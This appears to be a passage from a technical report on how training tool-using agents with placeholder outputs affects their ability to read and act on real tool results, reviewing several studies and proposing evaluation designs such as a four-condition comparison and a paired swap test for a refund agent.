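An agent trained on placeholders can read tool outputs less accurately than one trained on real outputs, either because it missed an improvement or because training also weakened the skill it already had. Suppose the base model, before any training on trajectories, compares promised and delivery dates correctly for 90 orders in 100, and training on real outputs raises that to 97. If the placeholder agent scores 90, it has kept its original skill but missed the 7-point improvement. If it scores 80, it has missed the improvement and training has also lowered its original score by 10 points.

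Comparing the two trained agents can't separate these cases, so any test also needs the base model's score, which the four-condition design in the next section includes. Reddy B and colleagues, for instance, give no score for the base model, so their 17.7-point gap could consist entirely of improvement that the lower-scoring agent failed to make.

The difference also affects what a developer should do. If training merely fails to improve how the agent reads order records, that matters little when the base model already reads them well, and the developer might accept it to protect privacy. If training erodes the skill, the agent has become worse at something it could already do, and training on more of the same data will probably make it worse still.

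Training on placeholders almost certainly won't improve a model's use of whatever the placeholders hide. For example, a model can't practice comparing dates if the record has no dates. Whether the training also erodes the model's existing ability to use real outputs is an open question, and the most relevant experiment is a side comparison in a paper about something else.

### Training on tool outputs as well as actions

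In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues tested whether a model benefits from learning to predict tool outputs as well as the agent's actions. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for one pass over the 50,000 terminal sessions generated by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In a terminal session, the agent types commands, and the tool output is whatever the terminal prints.

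Each model had two versions, trained on the same text. One used the usual loss mask, which counts only the agent's tokens, while the other's loss also included the terminal's output. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which ran for 135 steps on 2,392 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task and an automatic pass-or-fail check.

The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, again with 16 attempts at each. In the table, RL means reinforcement learning, pass@1 is the percentage of attempts that succeed, and pass@16 is the percentage of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

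| Model and loss | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, no fine-tuning | 1.2 | 5.6 | | |
| 4 billion, actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4 billion, actions and outputs | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 2.7 | 11.2 | | |
| 8 billion, actions only | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8 billion, actions and outputs | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

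Before reinforcement learning, predicting the outputs brought no clear benefit, and the larger model did slightly worse with it. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better with it at every number of attempts. The larger model solved 24 tasks with it and 21 without, but succeeded less often on a single attempt. On 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data, predicting outputs raised the reinforcement-trained models' pass@1 from 9.7 to 13.9 for the smaller model and from 12.7 to 14.2 for the larger one.

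The standard errors are about half a point for pass@1 and a little over one point for pass@16. They account only for random variation between attempts, so repeating the training could change the scores by more than that. The smaller model's gains in pass@1 are fairly convincing, but three extra tasks out of 89 are weak evidence.

The order of training also mattered. In another version, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on outputs for one pass, then on actions for another. After reinforcement learning, this version solved no more tasks than the action-only one at either model size. Models trained on outputs alone solved no tasks.

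To explain the results, they computed two gradients at each saved stage of fine-tuning, using 256 sessions held back from training. The gradient $g_{\text{act}}$ is the adjustment to the weights that would best reduce the loss on the agent's tokens, and $g_{\text{obs}}$ is the same for the output tokens. They compared the directions and the sizes of the two:

$$\cos(g_{\text{obs}}, g_{\text{act}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{obs}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{act}} \rVert}$$

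The cosine started at 0.83, so a step that improved the actions also improved the prediction of outputs. It fell to about zero within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, and from then on, learning to act taught the model almost nothing about predicting what the terminal would print. With the action-only loss, $r$ rose to about 41, while with both losses it stayed near 0.5. Much of the rise to 41 comes from the denominator, because $g_{\text{act}}$ shrinks as the model learns the actions.

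More tellingly, action-only training left the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before fine-tuning, even though it had real outputs in its context throughout. Evidently, fine-tuning can weaken a skill related to tool outputs simply because the loss doesn't cover it. But predicting an output is a different skill from reading one, and an agent that can't guess when an order arrived may still be able to read the date.

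Verma warns that a loss on tool outputs teaches a model to invent them. That can be true despite these results, because Zhang and colleagues measured completed tasks and didn't count invented outputs. They also trained their models with reinforcement learning afterwards, where an agent that invented a result would often fail the check.

A developer who wants to prevent absorption can't apply Zhang and colleagues' method of training on outputs to the original outputs. Applying it to placeholders is safe but nearly useless. Every output in Zhang and colleagues' data opens with the same short heading, and the model that trained on outputs improved most on that heading. It also improved on error lines and other varied text, from which it could learn what commands do. If every output is `[TOOL OUTPUT]`, the model can learn only that fixed text, which is like learning only the heading. Consistent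 surrogates would keep most of the varied text, and Peng and colleagues' models did well with a loss on every token of such data.

### Shuffled outputs and unrelated logs

Zhang and colleagues also tried two kinds of false output with the 8-billion-parameter model. One control paired the agent's actions with outputs from other sessions. The other replaced the outputs with logs from production computer systems, matched to the originals in length and format but unrelated to the agent's commands. All the scores below are from before reinforcement learning.

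| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | Errors per run | Errors followed by the same command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 40.5% |
| Actions only, true outputs in context | 9.2 | 18.2 | 23.7 | 55.5% |
| Actions and true outputs | 7.9 | 16.1 | 26.8 | 51.9% |
| Actions and shuffled outputs | 3.7 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 75.9% |
| Actions and unrelated logs | 7.9 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 42.6% |

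The model did as well with unrelated logs as with true outputs, but shuffled outputs removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning and left it barely better than the untrained model. This suggests that plausible but wrong outputs do more harm than recognisably irrelevant ones, as the toy model predicted. Terminal output from another session looks exactly like true output, so the model has to learn that real-looking output doesn't help it choose the next command. A production log looks different enough for the model to ignore it.

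The last column gives the share of error messages after which the agent typed exactly the same command again, which is the closest the paper comes to measuring whether an agent responds to what it reads. Repeating a command is sometimes sensible, for example after a time-out, and a few runs stuck in a loop could account for much of the total, but the gap is still wide. The model trained on shuffled outputs repeated the command after about three in four errors, or roughly 25 times per run. The model trained on logs did so about 6 times per run, and its rate of repetition was close to the untrained model's.

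The models' confidence in their commands also fits the idea that the model kept the logs separate. The margin between a model's first and second choices of token indicates how confident it is as it writes a command. This margin was nearly the same after training with logs (7.01) as after action-only training (7.00), which gave the model no outputs to learn. Training with true outputs reduced it to 6.56, and training with shuffled outputs reduced it to 6.59.

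The logs are the closest published case to training with a placeholder and testing with real outputs. The result favours the prediction that a model will act without using tool results only when it sees a recognisable marker, but several limitations weaken this evidence.

Each control had four attempts per task, against 16 for the main versions. The model trained on shuffled outputs succeeded in about 13 of 356 attempts, and the one trained on logs in about 28. The standard errors on the two pass@1 scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so the gap between them is unlikely to come from chance variation in the attempts, but we can't tell from the data whether logs are slightly better or worse than true outputs. Zhang and colleagues also didn't put either control through reinforcement learning, which cut repetition after errors to below 1% in the main versions and might have repaired some of the damage from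 shuffling.

Zhang and colleagues don't state outright whether the loss covered the false outputs, though they imply that it did by presenting the controls as variants of training on outputs. If it did, the model trained on shuffled outputs was taught both that outputs are no guide to action and that commands have random effects. A developer who shuffles outputs but masks them from the loss would teach only the first lesson. They also don't report what share of outputs the controls replaced. If some true outputs remained among the logs, the model had some practice in reading them, which weakens the comparison with a record made entirely of placeholders.

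An agent can solve some terminal tasks with a well-known sequence of commands, without reading the output, so the benchmark score doesn't measure reading. More than nine in ten attempts failed with every kind of fine-tuning in the table, and the tasks these models did solve may be the ones that required the least attention to the output. On the refund task, where the decision depends entirely on two dates, training with irrelevant outputs could do more damage than these scores suggest.

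Logs also differ from typed placeholders. They vary from one output to the next and keep the length of the originals, while `[TOOL OUTPUT]` is always the same few tokens, which probably makes it even easier to recognise. It is less clear what a model learns from typed placeholders inside an otherwise normal result. In `promised: [DATE_1], delivered: [DATE_2]`, the field names are real and only the values are missing. A model could learn to treat the bracketed strings as a special case, or it could learn that the `promised` and `delivered` fields don't affect the decision. The second lesson could carry over to use, where the same field names appear with real dates.

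The shuffled control is also some experimental evidence for the earlier warning against inventing the promised and delivery dates independently. A developer who can't keep the relation between the dates should probably use an obvious marker instead. Xia and Park found that agents work much better when a replacement keeps the original's structure, which is evidence against using a marker, but their finding concerns values that the next command needs, such as file paths, where the structure is correct.

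### Whether fine-tuning removes the ability to read

Research on ordinary fine-tuning also bears on the two predictions. Most chat models begin as base models, which only continue text. Developers then train them on examples of instructions and answers, and many of those answers depend on nothing in the user's message except the question.

In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested how instruction fine-tuning affects a model's reading. They hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and scored how many of its keywords a model could report. Most of the fine-tuned models did worse than their base versions. But when the team removed the chat template, the markers that label text as coming from the user or the assistant, performance recovered, and in some cases it was better than the base model's. The models could still read,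 but training had taught them to pay less attention to text that arrived in the format used for users' messages.

This supports the idea that a model can tie poor reading to a marker, but it isn't reassuring, because that marker is present in every conversation. For agents, the equivalent is the text that introduces each tool result, which appears around the placeholder in training and around the real output in use. An agent that ties its blind behaviour to `[TOOL OUTPUT]` loses the behaviour in use, but one that ties it to the introduction keeps it and looks generally weaker, even though the underlying skill has survived. The logs in the terminal experiment matched the real outputs in format, so they may have had the same introduction, in which case the good score with logs counts slightly against this worry.

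The same paper shows that a marker can also make a model draw more on the text it is given. Wang, Bai and colleagues used attention scores to find training examples in which the answer drew heavily on the user's text, which made up 10% to 23% of the instructions in three common datasets. They added a special token to those examples, trained the model, and then added the token to every test question. The share of keywords reported by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on one dataset rose from 34% to 70%, by far the largest effect. In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the score was already above 90% without the token, which left little room for improvement.

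In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether it repeated them or relied on what it had already learned. They also identified the attention heads (the components that carry information forward from earlier text) that most influenced the choice.

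The base models followed a single false sentence 65% to 87% of the time, while the tuned versions did so 22% to 37% of the time. Largely the same heads were responsible before and after tuning, but their strengths changed. Switching off the five heads that did most to carry the statement forward cut the base models' rate by 31 to 83 percentage points. Reading the context therefore seems to depend on a few components, which fine-tuning weakened in these models but did not replace. If training on placeholders works the same way, an agent could lose much of its responsiveness to outputs fairly quickly, and a modest amount of further training might restore it.

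When Pandere and colleagues presented the same false claim as a short, coherent passage with supporting details, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time. Tool outputs are usually terse, and `delivered: 6 March` is more like the single sentence than the passage. This probably matters little in the shop, because the model has no stored information about order 4417 for the output to contradict. It matters more for a tool that returns public facts, such as a company's current headquarters, where the model may give its own outdated answer instead.

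Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce the influence of the context, either. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared many base and tuned models on statements that contradicted their knowledge. The base models generally followed the context as much as the tuned ones or more, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted the stated belief 18.1% more often than its base version. The effect depends on the model and its training data, so one model's response to placeholder training may not hold for another.

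### Training that contains no tool outputs

If a lack of practice were enough to erode a model's ability to read tool results, the damage should be worst when it trains on tool calls and never sees a result. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 700 single-turn examples, in which the model receives a request, scores a point for writing the right call, and sees no result. They trained a second copy on about 700 multi-turn examples, which include earlier calls and their results.

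They tested both on BFCL, a standard benchmark of tool calling. Its multi-turn tasks require a series of calls, and its single-turn tasks come in two sets, one synthetic and one contributed by users. The scores are percentages.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Multi-turn | Single-turn, synthetic | Single-turn, from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Single-turn examples | 20.2 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
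| Multi-turn examples | 15.9 | 88.6 | 80.7 |

Training without any tool results lowered the score on the multi-turn tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 points for training with them. Liu, Qian and colleagues conclude that single-turn training largely preserved the multi-turn score. They suspect that the multi-turn examples did harm because they were noisy, with early mistakes that caused errors in later steps.

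That explanation is plausible, although the two sets differed in other ways. The team removed single-turn examples that the model already solved every time but left the multi-turn set as it was. They also rewarded correct formatting only in the single-turn case. They ran each kind of training only once, and multi-turn scores can vary by up to about 3 points with the random seed alone, so the drop of 2.5 may not be real. A better system prompt alone raised the untrained model's multi-turn score from 22.7 to 37.2, so small differences on this benchmark are poor evidence that a model has lost a skill.

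With more carefully selected multi-turn data and the better prompt, reinforcement learning raised the score from 37.2 to 39.4. Good multi-turn examples can evidently help, so a developer who trains without results may miss a small improvement. The single-turn experiment shows little sign that such training also erodes the model's existing ability.

The result offers only limited reassurance about placeholder records, because they require the model to act on a result it can't see, which single-turn examples never do. The record contains the decision to refund with nothing before it to justify that decision, and the decision counts towards the loss unless the developer excludes it. Reinforcement learning on seven hundred examples may also change the model less than supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of records.

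A developer can bring a placeholder record closer to the single-turn case by keeping the `get_order` call in the loss and masking every later token that the visible text no longer supports, including the decision. The agent then learns when to look up an order without being trained to guess the result. The later turns should stay in the record as context where possible, since Cai and colleagues found that shortened runs did harm on much longer tasks. Nobody appears to have tested this masking with real outputs restored, but it removes from the loss the tokens that would teach the agent to refund 70% of orders without reading them.

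## Testing whether the trained agent reads, checks and uses real outputs

To measure how training on placeholders affects an agent's use of real outputs, a developer needs to compare that agent with two other models: a second agent trained on real outputs, and the base model with no training on trajectories. If the developer tested only the first agent, a low score could also come from hard tasks, a weak base model or fine-tuning in general.

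### Four conditions and a base model

Both agents should learn from the same trajectories, one with the outputs intact and the other with the outputs replaced by placeholders. If privacy or licensing rules out training on the original outputs, the developer can record the trajectories on a test copy of the order system.

The developer runs each agent on new tasks, once with placeholders and once with real outputs. Write $Q_{PR}$ for the percentage of tasks completed by the agent trained on placeholders and deployed with real outputs, so that the first letter stands for training and the second for deployment. The gap is what the placeholder agent loses when real outputs return:

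$$G = Q_{PP} - Q_{PR}$$

The interaction compares this with the same difference for the agent trained on real outputs:

$$D = (Q_{PP} - Q_{PR}) - (Q_{RP} - Q_{RR})$$

The tasks have to be possible with both real outputs and placeholders. "Refund order 4417 in full" is suitable because the agent has to look up the order and pass on the amount, and in a run with placeholders the developer counts `[AMOUNT_1]` as the correct amount. "Refund order 4417 if it was late" is unsuitable because no agent can compare dates hidden by placeholders, so $Q_{PP}$ would be low however the agent was trained.

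Suppose the scores are as follows. All the numbers are invented, and the last two rows are alternatives.

| Model | Run with placeholders | Run with real outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on placeholders | 96 | 80 |
| Trained on real outputs | 85 | 97 |
| Base model, case A | 78 | 80 |
| Base model, case B | 78 | 90 |

The gap is $96 - 80 = 16$ points. This alone could mean that real outputs are harder to work with because they are longer and more varied. But the agent trained on real outputs does 12 points better with them than with placeholders, so $D = 16 - (85 - 97) = 28$. A positive $D$ means that, on average, the agents do better with the kind of output they trained on.

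Only the base model's score distinguishes erosion from a missed improvement, because the four trained scores, the gap and $D$ are the same in cases A and B. In case A, the base model also scores 80 with real outputs, so the agent missed a 17-point improvement. In case B, the base model scores 90, so training lowered the agent's score by 10 points.

$D$ also depends on how the agent trained on real outputs scores with placeholders, which most developers don't care about. If that score were 60 instead of 85, $D$ would rise to 53 even though the agent trained on placeholders had not changed. A developer who will only deploy with real outputs should therefore decide by comparing $Q_{PR}$ with the base model's score and with $Q_{RR}$, and use $D$ to confirm that a mismatch is involved.

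The two training sets should differ as little as possible apart from the outputs, which is difficult after a repair. If the developer excluded the word "late" from the loss in the placeholder records, the placeholder agent was trained to predict fewer words, in addition to not seeing the real outputs. Training a third agent on real outputs, with the same words excluded from the loss, would show how much of the difference between the first two agents comes from the exclusion.

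### The same design applied to another mismatch

May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, used these four conditions to study a mismatch unrelated to placeholders. Their agents write Python code, and each turn runs one block, which can call tools many times. A persistent runtime keeps the code's variables for the next turn, while a stateless runtime clears them after every turn but keeps progress on the task.

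In the main task, the agent is given 40 to 65 items and must inspect them to see their weights, values and classes. It has to choose a valuable selection from the allowed classes without exceeding a weight limit. May and colleagues had a stronger model solve the same 1,000 training instances under each runtime, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of records. They tested both agents in both runtimes on 25 new instances and scored each selection by its value as a share of the best possible value.

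They also varied the number of tool calls that one block of code could make.

| Trained in | Deployed in | Up to 80 calls per turn | Up to 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Interaction $D$ | | 0.43 | 0.73 |

With 80 calls per turn, the agent that lost its variables still did fairly well. The gap was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.32), but the agent used 4.4 times as many tokens as in the runtime it had trained in, because it kept inspecting the same items to rebuild its table. With 25 calls per turn, the gap was 0.59 (0.46 to 0.71). The limit stopped the inspection partway, the reset deleted the partial table, and the agent started again from the first item. It made 681 inspections per run but reached about 26 different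 items.

A developer who had tested only with a limit of 80 calls would have seen a moderate loss of quality and a large bill, and could easily have accepted both. Generous limits can also hide damage in a refund agent, which might ignore a `get_order` result, look the order up twice more before noticing the date, and still issue the right refund. The developer should therefore run every test under at least two call limits, one generous and one close to what the agent trained on real outputs needs, and record tokens and repeated calls along with the success rate.

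The larger loss under the tight limit is well supported for this task. May and colleagues found it again in a second set of runs with the same agents and after retraining with Mistral and Llama models. The gap was 0.40 to 0.55 larger under the tight limit. The effect didn't appear clearly in two smaller tasks with 16 instances each. In one of them, the agent had to work out a hidden rule. It scored 0.69 with persistent variables and 0.41 without them, although it never came near the limit of 80 calls. So a mismatch can show up without a tight limit, and a developer can't know in advance which setting it will appear in.

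An agent trained on placeholders gains information when it receives real outputs, so the closer comparison is the agent trained without persistent variables and then deployed with them. The agent trained with persistent variables lost something it had relied on. On the item task, the agent that gained persistent variables scored 0.23, compared with 0.51 without them. This suggests that useful information can hurt the performance of an agent that never trained with it. The evidence is weak because the agent's instructions and worked examples changed along with the runtime, and on the two smaller tasks the extra variables helped in some settings and hurt in another.

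May and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without retraining. When the limit interrupted a turn, they kept the variables and told the agent which ones it still had. The agent then started over after 31% of interruptions, down from 86%, but its score did not change. The rest of the prompt still said that variables reset, which may have confused the agent. Even so, a developer who adds "tool outputs are now real, so read them" to a placeholder agent's instructions should check whether the refunds are correct, as well as whether the agent appears to read the outputs.

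### Separate tests for reading, checking and using

The four conditions show whether the agent has a problem but not what kind. For example, an agent can extract a date correctly and then refund the order anyway, or use normal outputs well and fail only on errors. The following tests measure each ability separately. They all use outputs from a test copy of the order system, with randomly drawn dates and amounts.

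| Test | Cases | Suggested pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 200 outputs in formats absent from the training records | The 95% interval excludes a loss of 10 points or more against the base model |
| Checking | 100 outputs for each kind of fault, and 100 normal outputs | No refund based on a faulty output, and no more false alarms than the base model |
| Using | 200 pairs of orders that differ only in delivery date | At least 180 pairs correct, and the same limit on losses as for reading |
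| Invented values | The 400 runs of the 200 pairs | None in a tool call |

The thresholds are suggestions, and a shop that makes large refunds would want stricter ones. A fixed pass mark also isn't enough on its own, because a strong base model could lose a lot of skill and still reach it.

In the reading test, the agent reports one value from a tool output, such as the delivery date. The outputs should vary. For example, the date could be written as `2026-03-06` or "Fri 6 March", the fields could be rearranged, and the output could contain two customer orders or thirty irrelevant fields. Half of the questions should ask for the value in a message and half should require it as an argument in a tool call, since an agent may be able to do only one of these. A program converts the answers to a standard format and compares them with the true values.

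### Checking errors, empty results and the wrong order

Anyone testing whether the agent checks tool outputs has to define in advance what the agent may do after each fault. The definitions for the refund agent could be as follows.

| What the tool returns | Acceptable next step | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` finds no order | Ask the user to confirm the number | Refund, or a stated delivery date |
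| `get_order` times out | Repeat the call | Refund |
| `get_order` returns order 4471 instead of 4417 | Look up 4417 again, or report the discrepancy | Refund based on the wrong record |
| `issue_refund` times out | Look up the order to see whether the refund went through | A second refund straight away |
| A normal record | Continue with the task | A false report of a fault |

The normal records are necessary because an agent that refused to act on any output would otherwise pass. If the agent issues no wrong refunds in 100 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after no failures in $n$ cases is roughly $3/n$. To bring this limit below 1%, the developer needs 300 cases of each fault with no failures.

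*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made errors. It has 199 single-turn tasks and 22 ways of disturbing them, each based on a reported software problem or a published finding. Six of the 22 replace the result of the agent's first tool call with a fault: a time-out, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, malformed data, or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The agent gets credit if its next turn contains the correct call.

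That scoring rule works for look-ups but not for payments. An agent that repeats `issue_refund` after a time-out may refund the customer twice, and the benchmark's rule would count the repeated call as a success. The developer can reuse the error messages but should write separate scoring rules for tools that change something.

Across 21 models, the six errors lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. In one of the published comparisons, fine-tuning worsened the handling of tool errors while the ordinary score stayed the same. The accuracies after an error are calculated here from the drops that Zhou and colleagues report.

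| Version of Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | Accuracy after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no further training | 61% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning on tool use | 64% | 32% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on tool use | 60% | 2% |

The supervised version almost never recovered, even though it scored 60% on undisturbed tasks. With 199 tasks, the confidence intervals extend about 7 points either side, which is far too little to explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues did not use placeholders, so supervised fine-tuning on tool-use examples can cause this kind of damage by itself. A developer who compared a placeholder agent only with the base model might therefore blame the placeholders for damage that also occurs in the agent trained on real outputs.

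The test should score what the agent does after receiving a wrong output, and should not require it to express suspicion. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after completing the original version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. In one, it stated the problem clearly but then gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. The audit included no successful runs, and it doesn't measure the response to a wrong order record, because the disturbances affected instructions, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions. Still, it shows that a capable agent with no known history of placeholder training can be very poor at noticing bad input, so the test should compare the trained agent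 with its base model.

### The swap test

May and colleagues give a good reason to test use separately from reading. They calculated the best selection each agent could have made from the items it had inspected. For the persistent agent in the stateless runtime with 25 calls, that selection was worth 0.71 of the optimum, but the agent achieved only 0.09 of its value, so most of the loss came after the agent had seen the items. In the runtime it had trained in, the figures were 0.83 and 0.80. The calculation somewhat overstates what the agent could have achieved with the inspected items, because it assumes knowledge of the allowed classes, which the agent had to discover by trial.

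The swap test isolates this step in the refund task. The developer prepares 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same request, "Refund this order if it was late", and the same order record except for the delivery date. In one run, the order arrived after the promised date and the agent should refund it. In the other, it arrived on time and the agent should decline. The pair counts as correct only if the agent gets both right.

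Let $p_L$ be the probability that the agent refunds a late order and $p_O$ the probability that it refunds one that arrived on time. If the two runs are independent, the agent gets a pair right with probability $p_L(1-p_O)$ and exactly reversed with probability $(1-p_L)p_O$. The difference is

$$p_L(1-p_O) - (1-p_L)p_O = p_L - p_O$$

An agent whose decision doesn't depend on the date has $p_L = p_O$, so the difference is zero however often it refunds. The table applies this measure to four invented agents. The last column gives their accuracy on the shop's usual orders, 70% of which are late.

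| Agent | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Difference | Accuracy on usual orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds every order | 0% | 0% | 0 | 70% |
| Refunds 70% of orders at random | 21% | 21% | 0 | 58% |
| Refunds 97% of late and 30% of punctual orders | 68% | 1% | 67 | 89% |
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 90% | 0.3% | 90 | 95% |

Ordinary testing would miss the third agent's failure. It gets 89% of the shop's usual orders right, only six percentage points below the best agent, but it pays out on nearly a third of the orders it should decline.

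The promised dates should differ from pair to pair, or the agent could pass by refunding everything delivered after a certain day. Some deliveries should be only a day early or late, and some should fall on the promised date. Today's date in the system instructions has to come after both delivery dates. The request must not reveal whether the order was late. If the agent reasons aloud, the developer should also record the delivery date it mentions. A wrong date means the agent failed to read the output correctly, and a correct date followed by a wrong refund decision means it failed to use what it read.

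A second set of pairs can differ only in the amount, for instance 84.50 and 48.50, to test whether the agent passes the correct amount in the refund call. Placeholder training could damage either this ability or the ability to compare dates while leaving the other intact, particularly if the repair kept the amounts as references but removed the date comparison from the loss.

### How many pairs and how many training runs

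With 180 of 200 pairs correct, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 93%. For comparing two models on the same pairs, the important cases are the ones on which they disagree. If the base model alone is right on $b$ of the $n$ pairs and the placeholder agent alone is right on $c$, the estimated loss and its standard error are

$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

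Suppose the base model gets 180 pairs right and the placeholder agent gets 160, with $b = 28$ and $c = 8$. The loss is 10 points with a standard error of 2.9, so the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. This is clear evidence of erosion, although the size of the loss is uncertain.

Showing that there is no serious loss takes more data. If the two models are equally good and disagree on 10% of pairs, 200 pairs give a confidence interval of about ±4.4 points, which is narrow enough to exclude a 10-point loss but often not a 5-point loss. With 500 pairs, the interval shrinks to about ±2.8 points, and an equally good agent would usually pass the 5-point limit.

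These intervals cover only the choice of test orders. Another training run on the same data can produce a somewhat different agent, and the same agent's results can vary when a test is repeated. When May and colleagues repeated one of their smaller tests without changing anything, the score moved by 0.10. They trained three copies of the main agents with different random seeds and relied mainly on whether the effect had the same sign each time. Three training runs for each kind of record would be a reasonable minimum here, and the results of each run should be shown separately. If two placeholder agents pass the swap test and the third fails, an average would not show the developer that the same training data can produce an agent that fails.

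### Counting values that no output contains

An agent that has learned to invent results may pass the swap test and still tell the customer a false reference number. The developer can find such values with a program that extracts every amount, date, name and reference from the agent's tool calls and messages, then searches for each in the earlier tool outputs, the user's request and the system instructions. The program can reuse the repair procedure's list of alternative formats and its check for simple calculations.

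A person or a second model should review whatever remains, and Xu and colleagues' labels are useful for sorting it. They separate invented content, which the available evidence doesn't support, from corrupted values that the agent took from its input and passed on. These errors need different remedies, because an agent doesn't rely on its input when it invents a value but relies on it too readily when it passes on a corrupted one.

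Two kinds of unsupported value are worth counting separately. One is a leftover placeholder, such as `[AMOUNT_1]` in a message to a customer. The other is a value that matches one in the original training outputs. If the agent reports R-9031 for a new refund, and R-9031 was the reference for order 4417 before the developer replaced it, the agent probably learned the number from a record that still contained it. Short or common values will match by accident, so looking for matches is only informative for long references, full names and similar items.

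The count misses values taken from the wrong field. If an agent gives the promised date as the delivery date, that date appears in the output, so only the reading test will catch the error.

### Changing names to find what the agent relies on

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether fine-tuned agents understand their tools or have only learned the names. They renamed the actions in 16 test environments but kept the tasks, the descriptions and the effects of each action the same. The new names were synonyms in one version, such as `press` for `click`, and meaningless codes in the other, such as `z1`. The instructions and later outputs used the new names, and the environments rejected the old ones.

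The results for Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning show three patterns. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column counts attempts to use an old name after the names changed to synonyms.

| Environment | Model | Original names | Synonyms | Codes | Old names per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Untrained | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 0.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 0.83 |
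| Science experiments (SciWorld) | Untrained | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 0.01 |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 3.69 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Untrained | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 0.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 | 0.04 |

Under the new names, the agent kept nearly all of the benefit of training in the shopping tasks and roughly half or less of it in the science tasks. In the household tasks, training raised the score by 5 points under the original names but left the agent 10 to 15 points below the untrained model under the new ones. Without a comparison to the untrained model, that loss would have looked like a smaller benefit.

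The agents repeated invalid actions even after being corrected, which is more troubling than their scores. In one shopping run, the agent wrote `click`, received a message that the action was invalid and that it should use `press`, and wrote `click` again. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model made about 13 such attempts per task in the science environment. These agents had trained on ordinary records with real outputs, so a learned habit can override a tool output even without placeholders. This resembles the open-loop behaviour that placeholder training might encourage. A developer can measure it by renaming `issue_refund` and counting how often the agent uses the old name after a tool output has given the new one.

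Gu and colleagues also let agents choose between the old names and their synonyms, but the agents' choices poorly predicted how much their scores would fall when the old names were removed. In household tasks, AgentLM, a 70-billion-parameter agent, chose the old names about ten times as often as the synonyms, but its score fell by only 5 to 15 points without them. In a shopping environment it had no preference, but its score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when only the synonyms worked.

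The same technique can help decide between the rival predictions that placeholder training weakens an agent's use of outputs in general and that it creates a habit tied to particular markers. If an agent does badly on the swap test, the developer can rerun it with `delivered` renamed to `arrived_on`, and then with different text introducing each tool output. An agent that generally makes less use of outputs should do about as badly every time. If its score rises with the new field names, it probably learned from the placeholder records that the old fields don't matter. The developer should also run the base model on the same versions, because unfamiliar names may make the task harder or easier for any model.

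These tests are worth running on several checkpoints from training. Gu and colleagues found that early training on database tasks raised the ordinary score but lowered the score under new names, which later recovered. In the science environment, the gap between the two scores remained through eight passes over the data. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best ordinary score could therefore pick the one that depends most on familiar names.

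### Disturbances as controls

Some disturbances are useful as controls because they should not affect a placeholder agent any more than other agents. In *AgentRobustBench*, spelling mistakes and rewordings in the user's request or the tool descriptions lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. If a placeholder agent loses 20 points on misspelled requests, the model has a general problem, and a poor swap-test score is little evidence of how it uses tool outputs.

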